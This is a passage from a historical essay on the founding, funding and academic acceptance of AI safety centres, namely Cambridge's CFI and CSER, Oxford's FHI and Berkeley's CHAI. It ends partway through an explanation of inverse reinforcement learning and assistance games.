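Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the new centre would have the long-term safety of AI "at its core", but a broader remit than CSER's focus on catastrophe and superintelligence. He gave autonomous weapons as an example of a nearer-term problem. He was a little more cautious in *New Leverhulme Centre on the future of AI* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015), which he addressed to effective altruists. There he thanked them for supporting work on existential risk and called the remit only "slightly broader".

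The competition's terms probably encouraged breadth. The Trust wanted a centre with no equivalent in the world, and because FHI had been working on superintelligence for years, a second institute on that subject would have been hard to present as new. When CFI opened, the University of Cambridge (2016) described it as the first centre of its kind to examine both risks and benefits, in the short and long term.

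There were also better reasons for it. Some present problems directly affect long-term ones. Leverhulme CFI's *Autonomous Weapons* notes that the military potential of these weapons gives countries a strong incentive to develop high-level AI, so rules on weapons might also affect how fast and how carefully they develop more powerful systems. Other problems are much the same now and in the long term. A system that fails in unfamiliar conditions may mistake a sofa for a jaguar today, and a far more capable system with the same weakness could do much more damage.

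Cave told Harry Armstrong that no single discipline owned the question of AI's impact, and that computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists first had to learn to talk to one another. He thought this was a good moment to start because the subject was young and the companies were willing to listen. They feared that the public would turn against AI as a whole, as it had against genetically modified crops, and he believed that many people in them also wanted to do the right thing. Shanahan thought self-driving cars raised questions that needed answers soon, such as who is liable for an accident, but he also thought it would be reckless to ignore the possibility of human-level AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh later argued in a commentary that the split between near-term and long-term camps was "a mistake".

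The argument against breadth is that it would dilute the work on catastrophic risk. Very few people studied the worst outcomes, whereas driverless cars and military robots already had the attention of companies, lawyers and governments. Each post devoted to those subjects left one fewer for research on the worst outcomes. The danger was greater at Cambridge because CSER, a centre devoted to existential risk, expected much of its AI research to be taken over by CFI, which had many other interests.

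CFI's broad scope probably took little money away from narrower work on catastrophic risk. The Trust had offered its £10 million for something new and wide-ranging, and CSER probably could not have got the same sum for catastrophic risk alone. CFI also supported some of the narrower work through its alignment project, which was led by the teams at FHI and Berkeley.

The effect on priorities was easier to see. Hawking's speech at the opening listed new weapons, oppression by the powerful and economic disruption alongside the possibility that AI would develop "a will of its own". In his interview with Harry Armstrong, published in March 2017, Cave said that he did not lie awake worrying about robots with machine guns. He thought a public backlash that deprived people of AI's benefits was then as big a risk as the technology itself. He also worried that people would come to depend on machines,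 lose their skills and have no meaningful work. These concerns are serious but very different from Tallinn's fear of dying in an AI accident. CFI's later projects moved further in the same direction, and by the time Price counted ten, they included one on AI and democracy and another on the stories people tell about intelligent machines.

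## Berkeley founds the Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016

Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016, with most of its money coming from Open Philanthropy. Russell also headed the Berkeley spoke of CFI, which opened two months later.

### Russell's quarrel with his field

Russell had been programming since his schooldays in London, when he took a computing course to avoid compulsory rugby and wrote a program that taught itself noughts and crosses. He and Peter Norvig of Google wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook on AI. Its first edition, in 1994, had a section called "What if we do succeed?" In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said that people in AI were not thinking about the question much, probably because success seemed too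 far away.

In 1998 he developed inverse reinforcement learning, which he later refined with the computer scientist Andrew Ng. The method reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with someone's behaviour and working back to the reward they are after. A household robot that sees its owner grind coffee beans every morning should infer that the owner wants coffee. The robot learns this goal so that it can help the owner, and does not adopt it as its own.

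Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) traces Russell's later views to a sabbatical in Paris in 2014. He was on the metro, learning his choir part in Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it struck him that the purpose of AI should be to improve the overall quality of human experience, though he did not see how a machine could know what would do so. A few months later, he talked to Nick Bostrom at a meeting at the German foreign ministry and realised that inverse reinforcement learning might be the answer, because a machine that was unsure what people wanted could learn it from what they did.

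This put him at odds with most AI researchers, who worked on ways for a machine to achieve a goal and took the goal itself as given. In their view, if the machine did something terrible, the fault lay with whoever had chosen the goal. Russell replied in an essay for Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, that nobody would accept this excuse from him, because people expect one another to learn what is worth wanting as well as how to get it.

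Russell put the danger more formally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). Suppose a situation has *n* variables and the machine's objective depends on only *k* of them. The machine will often push the rest to extreme values if this helps it even slightly with the *k* that count. A machine told only to cut a factory's costs, for example, would accept any amount of pollution to save a penny. Making the machine more capable only makes it better at finding such solutions. Russell later called the fixed, known objective AI's "standard model". *If We Succeed* (2022) proposes replacing it with machines that are uncertain what the true objective is, an idea that became the core of CHAI's research.

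Russell reminded people who thought AI could not threaten humanity for centuries that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good warning against confidence, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is. Russell also argued that companies had a commercial reason to want the problem solved, even without superintelligence. Household robots would soon need a fair grasp of human values, and if one of them cooked the family cat because the fridge was empty, nobody would buy another.

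Russell said he aimed for AI that was "provably aligned" with human values. He told Quanta Magazine that the phrase was deliberately provocative, because human values may always remain partly mysterious and it is hard to prove anything about them. He hoped to show that a machine had the basics right and could not do much harm, even if it missed some details. He also acknowledged a limit that follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish running. If a machine could rewrite itself as any program, nobody could prove that every later version would be safe. Russell did not know whether real machines would be able to change that freely.

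By then he was also campaigning. He drafted the open letter that FLI issued in January 2015, and was the first to sign it.

### The other researchers

CHAI started with seven other senior researchers, all already professors. Berkeley computer scientist Pieter Abbeel worked on robots that learn from human demonstrations, and his colleague Anca Dragan studied how robots and people can understand and anticipate each other. Tom Griffiths, a Berkeley psychologist, built mathematical models of how people think, including the mistakes they make. CHAI needed such models because people often act against their own wishes. A machine that assumed every choice showed what a person wanted would conclude that a smoker who keeps failing to quit does not want to quit.

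The other four were computer scientists at Cornell and Michigan. At Cornell, Joseph Halpern studied reasoning about knowledge and uncertainty, and Bart Selman worked on automated reasoning. At Michigan, Satinder Singh Baveja specialised in reinforcement learning, and Michael Wellman used economics and game theory to study how software agents interact. Game theory matters here because a person who knows that a machine is watching may act differently, for instance by demonstrating a task slowly.

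Open Philanthropy listed topics the group might study. One was how to learn values from several sources at once, such as text and video. Another was how to give a machine a goal that involves something like health or death, which nobody has fully defined and the machine cannot observe directly. The list also included human inconsistency and trade-offs between different people's wishes.

The researchers' fears varied. Joe Carmichael of the news site Inverse asked Selman which AI disaster was most likely, and Selman chose an arms race in autonomous weapons, which was not on Open Philanthropy's list. Selman also said in Carmichael's article, *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, that many researchers thought the risks were manageable and the benefits would be tremendous.

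### Why Open Philanthropy wanted an academic centre

Open Philanthropy recommended over $100 million in grants in 2016, up from less than $20 million in 2015. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why AI was a major priority that year. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had.

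Karnofsky thought that the few organisations working on the risks employed hardly anyone with much experience of mainstream AI research, while AI researchers had little incentive in their own field to take up the subject. His staff asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers they did not already know well, and got 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, though some likely sceptics declined to talk. Most of the researchers did not seem to have spent much time thinking about the risks.

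A centre at Berkeley was one way to close this gap. Open Philanthropy had talked to Russell several times about supporting his work, and after setting its 2016 priorities it began to discuss a centre with him in more detail. On 29 August, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced the resulting grant of $5,555,550 over five years.

Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for wanting a centre:

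- Researchers who were curious about AI safety would find it much easier to learn about the subject and discuss it, and more of them might make it their career.
- People already working on AI safety could give it more of their time and do better work.
- A well-funded centre at a major university would help to establish the subject as a normal part of AI and machine learning.

It also wanted to support Russell himself. It knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on these risks, and it thought he explained them well and had a good reputation in the field.

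The decision drew on an unfinished study of how earlier fields had grown. Open Philanthropy's impression was that successful attempts to build a field very often included paying for new academic centres. Muehlhauser (2017) reported the results in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, where his most detailed case was bioethics. The Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for the field's first major institute, the Hastings Center, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for the second, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, in 1971. Within three years the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students, and its early staff wrote two of the field's most influential texts. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of medical schools did by 1984.

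Muehlhauser thought these funders had done the obvious things and then "got lucky". American doctors had largely neglected medical ethics, so when government commissions and courts needed experts, the bioethicists were available. He also found two cases that went badly, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology. Their advocates had appealed to the public before doing much technical work and had disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who became hostile. This may have stunted both subjects.

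AI safety could have gone the same way. In 2016 the public knew it mainly through Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and AI researchers could easily have seen it as an attack by outsiders. Russell was much harder to see as an outsider, because he had co-written their textbook. This is probably the best argument for the grant, though it supports funding Russell at least as much as funding centres. Successful fields often had new centres, but that does not show how often new centres succeed. Fields that never took off are also less likely to have left histories for Muehlhauser to read.

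### The budget

Russell already had some research money, but most of it was spoken for or soon would be.

| Source | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $340,000 |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder | $280,000 |
| Leverhulme Trust, over ten years | $1,500,000 |

The Leverhulme money, roughly a tenth of the grant for CFI, came to only $150,000 a year. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new money.

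Russell had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the answer, which was months away and might well be a rejection. It knew of no other funder likely to give the centre a large sum soon, and it thought a long commitment would make it easier for Russell to recruit. But its grant averaged $1.1 million a year, less than he hoped to spend even at the start.

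### A forecast of the centre's progress

Open Philanthropy had begun to record numerical predictions about its grants so that it could check its judgement later. For CHAI, it gave a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation in the field.

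CHAI spent about $1.45 million in 2018 and reached $2 million only in 2019, a year later than predicted. If these figures leave out researchers whom other organisations paid to work with CHAI, the true total was somewhat higher. The centre had taken time to hire people. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, it held its first annual workshop in May 2017, its assistant director arrived that October, and Andrew Critch became its first research scientist in March 2018. Money was probably not the main constraint, because at the end of 2019 CHAI had about $4.65 million in cash and pledges, more than two years' spending.

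The part of the forecast about reputation probably came true, since Open Philanthropy later renewed the grant for about twice as much. It is less clear how Open Philanthropy scored the forecast. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, writes that the person who made a prediction usually scores it too, often when the grant comes up for renewal. He reports accuracy for the whole organisation, not for each grant.

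One of his measures is the Brier score, which for a single prediction is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The CHAI forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 either way, so it could not have made Open Philanthropy look accurate or inaccurate by this measure. It was more useful as a record of what the funder would have counted as a good start, and by that standard CHAI was a little slow.

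### Later grants

Open Philanthropy added $200,000 over two years in November 2019 for research by graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. Open Philanthropy also supported CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that Critch had helped to launch. One of these grants, $705,000 over two years, partly paid for machine learning researchers whom the non-profit hired to work with CHAI.

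Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates the large renewal to January 2021, some months before the first grant was due to end. Open Philanthropy gives the amount as $11,955,246 over five years, for more research and student training. It updated that figure in April 2024, so the sum it approved in 2021 may have been different. The renewal averages about $2.4 million a year, close to what CHAI was already spending and far below the $7 million Russell had once foreseen.

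The three grants to the university total $17.7 million, close to the $20.4 million that Open Philanthropy awarded to FHI. CHAI's other donors gave much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, had given nearly $780,000 by June 2022, according to an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Leo (2022).

### A centre for computer scientists

Unlike most of FHI's researchers, CHAI's senior researchers had university posts that did not depend on grants. CHAI could therefore spend much of its money on junior people, many of them doctoral students. Russell told FLI, in Conn's *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), that he hoped to find excellent students and postdocs and "start training the researchers who will take this forward".

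The British centres mainly hired people who already had doctorates, often in philosophy or the social sciences, for two or three years at a time. A doctorate in computer science at an American university usually takes five years or more. The student learns to do ordinary machine learning research, publishes at the same conferences as other researchers in the field, and leaves with a degree that any AI company or computer science department recognises. A student who loses interest in AI safety still has a career, so entering the subject this way was much less risky for a young researcher than taking a short contract at an institute for existential risk.

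The students also made the subject easier for others to learn, as Open Philanthropy had hoped. One of them, Rohin Shah, wrote weekly summaries of new alignment research for his colleagues, and in April 2018 he began publishing them as the *Alignment Newsletter*.

CHAI's research was narrower than that of the British centres. CFI had opened with seven projects, on subjects from autonomous weapons to whether a machine could be a person, while most of CHAI's work on AI safety concerned how a machine can learn what people want. This focus made it easier for students and supervisors to build on one another's results, but it also made the value of the work depend heavily on Russell's diagnosis of the danger. If the main danger came from people who deliberately misused AI, or from companies and countries racing to build it, a machine that understood its owner's wishes perfectly would not remove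 that danger.

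## How the centres won acceptance in their universities, 2012–2021

Berkeley had little reason to doubt the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), whose senior researchers there were already established professors. The British centres found it harder to win acceptance because many academics did not take their subject seriously. Sandberg recalls that several of the topics studied at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) once drew "sneers of derision".

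The British centres had to win over the colleagues and administrators in their universities who could approve or block an appointment. They also had to win over people outside the university whose opinion mattered, including AI researchers, funders and governments. The two groups were not always impressed by the same things.

### Senior professors

Huw Price held Cambridge's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy, so the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had a supporter in the department from the start. In their plans for the 2014 national research assessment, Cambridge's philosophers listed playing a central part in developing CSER as one of their four main objectives, although the centre did not yet employ any researchers. Seven years later, in the University of Cambridge's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, they called CSER "an outstanding success" and noted that it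 had grown larger than its main rival, FHI.

Partha Dasgupta, the Cambridge economist who had joined the failed European bid, later chaired CSER. In May 2014 he co-organised a workshop at the Vatican, where he urged the Pope in person to speak about climate change. A Vatican report followed in April 2015, with Dasgupta as one of its four corresponding authors, and it partly informed the Pope's encyclical on the environment, *Laudato si'*. Cambridge later counted this work as part of CSER's influence. But CSER hired its first researcher only in September 2015, so the Vatican almost certainly listened to Dasgupta because he was a famous economist, not because of CSER, which benefited from his reputation.

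Stuart Russell did something similar for CHAI among computer scientists, who might have ignored a philosopher or an astronomer.

### Hosts outside the departments

Even with a professor's support, a philosophy department was an odd place for people who studied pandemics or machine learning. The centres relied on bodies that Oxford and Cambridge both had for research across departments.

The Oxford Martin School gave FHI its first funding and the recognised job of looking out for long-term problems, while the School's other institutes took on more specific ones. The School's director, Ian Goldin, wanted researchers to be able to answer "so what?", and the School supported contacts with policymakers for those who could. FHI also shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, whose philosophers agreed that ethics could be about global policy and future generations as well as the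 care of individual patients.

The Faculty of Philosophy still controlled FHI's appointments. According to Sandberg, FHI found it nearly impossible to make senior appointments from other disciplines. It also struggled to hire people without a conventional academic background, which he says sometimes prevented it from hiring people from under-represented groups.

CSER developed within CRASSH, which was itself interdisciplinary. The University of Cambridge reports that CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) planned their own recruitment, with help from the departments. Their researchers came from fields as different as ecology, law, literary studies and synthetic biology. Such appointments probably seemed less strange in CRASSH than they would have in a philosophy faculty.

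### Funders that academics respected

Most academic funders ask specialists to review an application before funding it. A grant from one of them, unlike even a large gift from a rich enthusiast, is therefore evidence to a sceptical department that specialists outside the centre thought the work was sound.

Cambridge devoted its single bid in the Leverhulme Trust's competition to the future of AI. This was probably the clearest sign before 2016 that the university as a whole, and not just a few of its professors, took the subject seriously. The Isaac Newton Trust, a charity that supports research at Cambridge, later backed CSER for five years.

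FHI had its own respectable grant from the European Research Council but depended increasingly on Open Philanthropy. The donation behind Open Philanthropy's 2018 award was then, according to Sandberg, the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, but it did not prevent the hiring freeze in 2020.

### Machine learning conferences

Many people who built AI systems doubted there was any real science in AI safety. Sandberg says FHI's researchers began attending and publishing at AI conferences partly to answer this doubt and partly because the work interested them.

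Computer scientists present much of their most important work at peer-reviewed conferences. In June 2016, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and FHI's Armstrong presented a paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in New York on machines that people can safely interrupt. Orseau's involvement probably helped the work gain acceptance as much as the venue did, since it showed that a leading AI company thought the problem worth an employee's time.

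A reviewer who accepts such a paper agrees that its reasoning is correct and that the problem is interesting, but need not believe that AI might one day kill everyone. A researcher could accept a theorem about interrupting a machine, for example, while reserving judgement on the claims in *Superintelligence*. This made conferences a good way for the centres to begin gaining acceptance.

Conference papers were less useful inside a philosophy faculty, whose members could not easily judge them and did not normally publish in that way.

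### Famous advisers

The founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) already had Cambridge's name to lend the subject respectability. They added an international advisory panel, which the centre says included Stephen Hawking.

In September 2014 CSER had no researchers and almost no research to describe, so its famous names were most of what a stranger could know about it. *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014), a blog post from the University of Auckland's physics department, introduces the centre by naming its founders and three of its advisers, Hawking, Elon Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark. The blogger had heard of CSER through a TED talk by Martin Rees, one of the founders. The post also suggests a link between CSER's interest in fragile networks and the work of a New Zealand research centre on complex systems.

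CSER's panel of famous advisers, which included Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, cost little and attracted attention quickly. But advisers do not have to read a centre's papers, so their names are not evidence of the quality of its work. Musk and Hawking also attracted headlines about killer robots, which made other academics uneasy. When Cambridge's philosophers had to make an official case for CSER in 2021, they did not mention the panel.

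### The 2021 research assessment

The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is a national exercise in which expert panels grade the research of British universities. Universities take it seriously because public funding bodies use the grades to share out research money. According to REF's *Results and submissions*, a department's publications counted for 60% of its grade in 2021, its research environment for 15%, and its impact, or effect outside universities, for 25%.

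To show impact, departments submitted short case studies in which they described some research, claimed that it had changed something, and listed evidence. Larger departments had to submit more. Cambridge's philosophers and historians of science jointly submitted six. One was about CSER, and another, on the governance of AI, drew on CFI's work.

In its case for CSER, the University of Cambridge claimed that the centre had helped to build a new field and had led governments and companies to pay more attention to existential risk. The case is the strongest official evidence that Cambridge valued the centre.

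| Claim | Evidence listed |
|---|---|
| CSER influenced newer organisations, including the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Nuclear Threat Initiative | Statements from FLI's president and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's vice-chair |
| It created a parliamentary group for future generations | Statement from the group's coordinator |
| It inspired a campaign for a Future Generations Bill | Statement from the group's co-chair |
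| It significantly influenced the European Commission's white paper on AI | A copy of CSER's own advice |
| It contributed to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons | The final report of a UN meeting |
| It inspired Finland's government to commission a report on existential risk | Statement from a professor at Tampere University |
| Dasgupta's Vatican work informed *Laudato si'* | The encyclical |
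| The "Malicious Use" report, written with FHI and others, changed how AI companies publish research | Official reports that cite it, and a statement from the Partnership on AI, an industry coalition |

A 2018 paper in *Futures*, co-written by Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student, recommended an all-party group for future generations, an informal body of MPs and peers without official powers. CSER's researchers then set one up with politicians from several parties and ran its secretariat for the first year. The group held five events in Parliament on technological risk. John Bird, a member of the House of Lords, became its co-chair in 2019. He confirmed that neither his campaign nor the draft bill would have existed without CSER.

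This is good evidence that CSER had a practical effect, but weaker evidence that the research persuaded anyone, because the centre's own people carried out the paper's main recommendation. The bill was also only a draft.

The evidence for the claim about the European Commission is much weaker. A copy of CSER's advice proves only that CSER sent it. To show that the advice had a significant influence, Cambridge would have needed evidence from the Commission, such as a passage in the white paper that followed CSER's wording or an official who remembered using the advice.

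Six of the twelve pieces of evidence were statements from individuals, not all of whom were independent of CSER. Tegmark, FLI's president, was well placed to know whether CSER had helped FLI, but he was also on CSER's advisory panel. Jaan Tallinn had helped to found both organisations.

Credit for the Finnish report is hard to divide. Sandberg traces the report to a workshop that Finland's foreign ministry organised with the Global Priorities Project, a joint venture of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Haydn Belfield, who co-wrote the report, worked at CSER from January 2017. Both accounts may be correct, since people moved easily between the two universities, but it is unclear from Cambridge's case how much of the work CSER did.

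Every case of this kind has a more basic problem. A university writes it to win a grade and leaves out whatever failed. The university can trace a bill or a citation back to a researcher, but it cannot show what would have happened if the centre had never existed, or that anyone is safer. CSER's purpose was to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody can observe a small change in the probability of something that has not happened.

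The panel graded each case but published only combined results, so there is no published grade for CSER. Four of Cambridge's six cases received the top grade of four stars, according to the University of Cambridge's *Success in REF 2021*, and the other two earned three and two stars between them. CSER's may have been one of the four. The announcement's examples of the university's impact are computer games, AI regulation, civil partnerships and wellbeing, not existential risk, but there is no evidence linking those examples to the top grades.

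### Oxford's submissions

Oxford also submitted FHI's work, and had done so before. According to the REF, its philosophers entered seven cases for the 2014 assessment, including one on existential risk and another on Nick Bostrom's argument that people may be living in a computer simulation.

The first of these, the University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, contained mostly evidence about who had consulted Bostrom and how many people had heard of him. He had advised the US State Department's Global Futures Forum, the arms company BAE Systems and the reinsurer Amlin, among others, and a BBC article about his work had 1.2 million readers in a day. Oxford also credited him with inspiring the new centre at Cambridge. The case contained few examples of decisions changed by this attention, and the most definite was Amlin's decision to pay for research at FHI.

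For 2021, REF's *Impact case study database* lists eight cases from Oxford's philosophers, including one called "AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance". In it, Oxford credited *Superintelligence* with sales of more than 250,000 copies and translations into 31 languages, and also claimed influence on Parliament. Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI had given evidence to a House of Commons committee in March 2016, and the committee later recommended a standing commission on AI. Oxford cited the exact paragraphs, so anyone could check the recommendation. Some of its other parliamentary examples were weaker evidence of influence. After Bostrom testified to a House of Lords committee, the committee recommended more money for doctoral places in AI, which universities and companies would have wanted anyway.

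The most interesting evidence came from Open Philanthropy, which called FHI an "invaluable pioneer and thought partner". Open Philanthropy was by then FHI's main funder, so its praise was not disinterested. But Oxford was claiming that FHI had helped to turn AI safety into a cause for philanthropists, and a philanthropist's account of its own reasons is about the best evidence available for that claim. Open Philanthropy's chief executive had also said publicly in 2016 that *Superintelligence* helped to change his mind. This evidence does not show what other academics thought of FHI.

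Oxford did worse on impact than Cambridge. The REF gave 43.8% of Oxford's impact submission four stars and left 12.5% unclassified, which earns no credit. The unclassified share equals the weight of one case in eight. The results do not show which case it was, and there is no particular reason to think it was FHI's.

### Currie on academic incentives

Adrian Currie's *Existential Risk, Creativity and a Well-Adapted Science* (2018), one of the publications behind Cambridge's case, questioned whether ordinary academic success was the right aim. Currie, a philosopher of science at CSER from 2016 to 2018, argued that the way scientists earn jobs and grants discourages the kind of work that the study of existential risk needs.

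Existential risks are unusual problems because nobody can collect data on past human extinctions, and the most worrying technologies may not exist yet. Currie thought that researchers would therefore have to be creative, meaning willing to try ideas far from what their colleagues already accepted. But a young scientist who does this may spend two years on an idea that fails, and then have no publications to show the next employer. A small addition to an established line of work is much safer. Currie called a science "well adapted" if its rewards suit the problem it is trying to solve. He thought most of science was badly adapted to studying existential risk, and he proposed changing the rewards.

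FHI's early years support him, since the need to look respectable to other academics had affected both its papers and its hiring.

The best reply is that conservative standards also keep out bad work, which matters more in a subject where events may not expose a mistaken theory for decades. Researchers in a new field who abandon ordinary standards also give sceptics an easy reason to ignore them. Currie could answer that he wanted bolder questions without looser arguments, but reviewers often find it hard to tell bold ideas from poor ones.

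FHI tried to shelter people from academic pressure and took chances on unusual candidates. It could take those chances because it hired researchers on two- or three-year contracts and, by Sandberg's estimate, offered extensions to only about 30% of them. This let FHI correct hiring mistakes, but the researchers bore most of the risk.

Cambridge was more cautious. Most of its junior researchers came from established disciplines, and it encouraged them to stay employable in those fields by publishing in leading journals and gaining teaching experience. It also helped those who wanted to stay in the new field to apply for their own grants. Currie took the first route and moved to a tenure-track post at Exeter. The policy helped young researchers and probably reassured the departments, but it left in place the incentives he had criticised. One of the strongest is the REF, to which Cambridge submitted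 his paper.

### Cremer and Kemp on methods and donors

Private donors gave the centres one way around the caution of academic funders. In December 2021 the paper *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER, criticised the field that these donors had helped to build and in which both researchers worked.

Cremer and Kemp thought that a school of thought they named the "techno-utopian approach" had too much influence. It combined the hope that technology would transform human beings, the view that the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing, and a strong priority for people who might live in the far future. Few people hold all three beliefs. Yet the usual definition of existential risk includes the loss of humanity's "potential", and what counts as a loss depends on what one hopes humanity will become. For example, someone who never wanted people to settle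 other galaxies would not consider it a catastrophe if they never did.

Cremer and Kemp also thought that researchers on existential risk used narrow methods, paying too much attention to lists of hazards, such as AI or engineered viruses, and too little to what makes societies fragile. Specialists in natural disasters study how exposed and vulnerable a society is, as well as the hazard itself, because the same earthquake can kill a few people in one city and thousands in another. Cremer and Kemp worried about drastic remedies too, including the mass surveillance that Bostrom had discussed as a possible defence against very destructive technologies. They wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from the ethics of whether and why this would be bad, and to give a wider public some say in policy.

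They also objected to the field's dependence on a few donors, who might share its assumptions and whom researchers would be reluctant to offend. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cremer wrote that some colleagues had tried to stop the paper's publication because they feared it would deter funders. She said she did not know whether the fear was justified. Even if it was unfounded, researchers who expect to lose funding for criticising a donor's views may keep quiet.

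Cremer also reported that people first responded by saying the field was already diverse and no single approach dominated it. This described CSER better than FHI. CSER employed Kemp, drew on many disciplines and had grants from Templeton and the Isaac Newton Trust as well as private donations. It had also studied the fragile systems on which societies depend. FHI had one dominant funder and a director closely associated with the ideas that Cremer and Kemp criticised.

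A second reply is that the case for preventing extinction does not depend on those ideas. Toby Ord of FHI had argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that people could also care about preventing it for the sake of those alive today, or out of respect for what earlier generations had built. This answers the charge that only believers in a technological utopia have reason to worry. It is a weaker answer to the point about definitions, because people who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree about which other futures would be nearly as bad.

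Sandberg takes almost the opposite view of donors. He says that unrestricted money from a foundation that shared FHI's aims left the institute's researchers free to do what they thought most useful. Anyone who accepts Currie's argument has reason to take this seriously, since academic funders had not offered such freedom. But a researcher who came to doubt those shared aims might have felt less free. Several donors with different views would have been safer than one, and Cambridge came closer to having them.

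### Acceptance at home and outside

By 2021 both universities had high praise for their centres. The University of Oxford's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)* credits FHI with 34 staff, half the total in the philosophy faculty's three established research centres. FHI had brought in £8.2 million of research income, in a period when the faculty won just over £27 million in outside research funding. It had funded 16 doctoral scholarships in two years and trained eight to ten young researchers a year. The faculty expected FHI to develop its links with computer science, international relations and the biosciences over the next five years.

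By then the hiring freeze had begun, and according to Sandberg it covered fundraising too. On 14 October 2020, an Open Philanthropy officer emailed a statement praising FHI, for use in Oxford's impact case. The faculty evidently found FHI useful for the national assessment, but this did not make it easier for FHI to hire.

AI was no longer an unfashionable subject at Oxford, and Bostrom's institute, FHI, had helped to make it respectable. In September 2020 the same faculty launched an Institute for Ethics in AI. The university noted that the new institute's work would overlap with FHI's, but the faculty appointed two philosophers to permanent posts associated with the new institute rather than FHI.

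Ordinary ties to departments and host institutions therefore worked best for winning acceptance within the universities. Price belonged to the department whose support CSER needed, and CRASSH was designed to host mixed groups of researchers. Philosophers and historians of science with permanent posts led some of CFI's programmes, which gave their departments a stake in its success. Bostrom was also a professor in his faculty, but Sandberg admits that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" and several times misjudged how its messages would sound to other parts of Oxford.

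Respected funders helped the centres win acceptance both inside and outside the universities. They persuaded Cambridge to endorse CFI, though a European grant and a record donation did not protect FHI. Conference papers, famous advisers and a bestselling book mainly changed opinion outside the universities, bringing the centres recruits, donors and invitations to Parliament. There is little sign that they made a host university more willing to approve an appointment. This comparison covers only two British universities, and other differences between them, including the personalities involved, may explain some of these results.

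Even the University of Cambridge, which accepted CSER and CFI, did not pay their researchers. It acknowledged that the centres hired people "where funding can be found".

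## Berkeley's research on machines that are uncertain about human goals, 2016 to now

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) had an easier time with its university than the British centres had with theirs. Most of its safety research grew out of Stuart Russell's idea of building machines whose only aim is to give people what they want, but which start out uncertain what that is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student at Berkeley, worked out the mathematics with Russell and two other professors, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. Their first paper on the idea appeared in June 2016, two months before CHAI's launch.

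### Inferring goals from behaviour

The idea builds on inverse reinforcement learning, Russell's method of inferring goals from behaviour. The machine looks for a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, that would make the person's behaviour the best choice. Usually many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, someone who walks past a café every morning may dislike coffee, or may like it but care more about getting to work on time.

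People also make mistakes, so many versions of the method assume only that a person is "noisily rational", choosing better actions more often than worse ones. A common formula makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β*V*), where *V* is the action's value to the person and β measures how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action. The machine starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible reward function, and revises these probabilities as it observes more behaviour.

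*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to build helpful machines. One is that a robot might copy its owner's goals and, for example, want coffee for itself. Designers can easily avoid this by permanently setting the robot's objective to maximising the owner's reward.

The other flaw is that the standard method assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it, because a learner who only watches gets no explanations and no chance to ask questions or practise. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and mention what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hotplate. A good learner would ask what the steam button does and try making a cup, even if the first one turned out badly.

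### The assistance game

To make room for teaching, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors described the situation as a game for two players, a human and a robot. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but most researchers now call it an assistance game. Its ingredients are:

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player;
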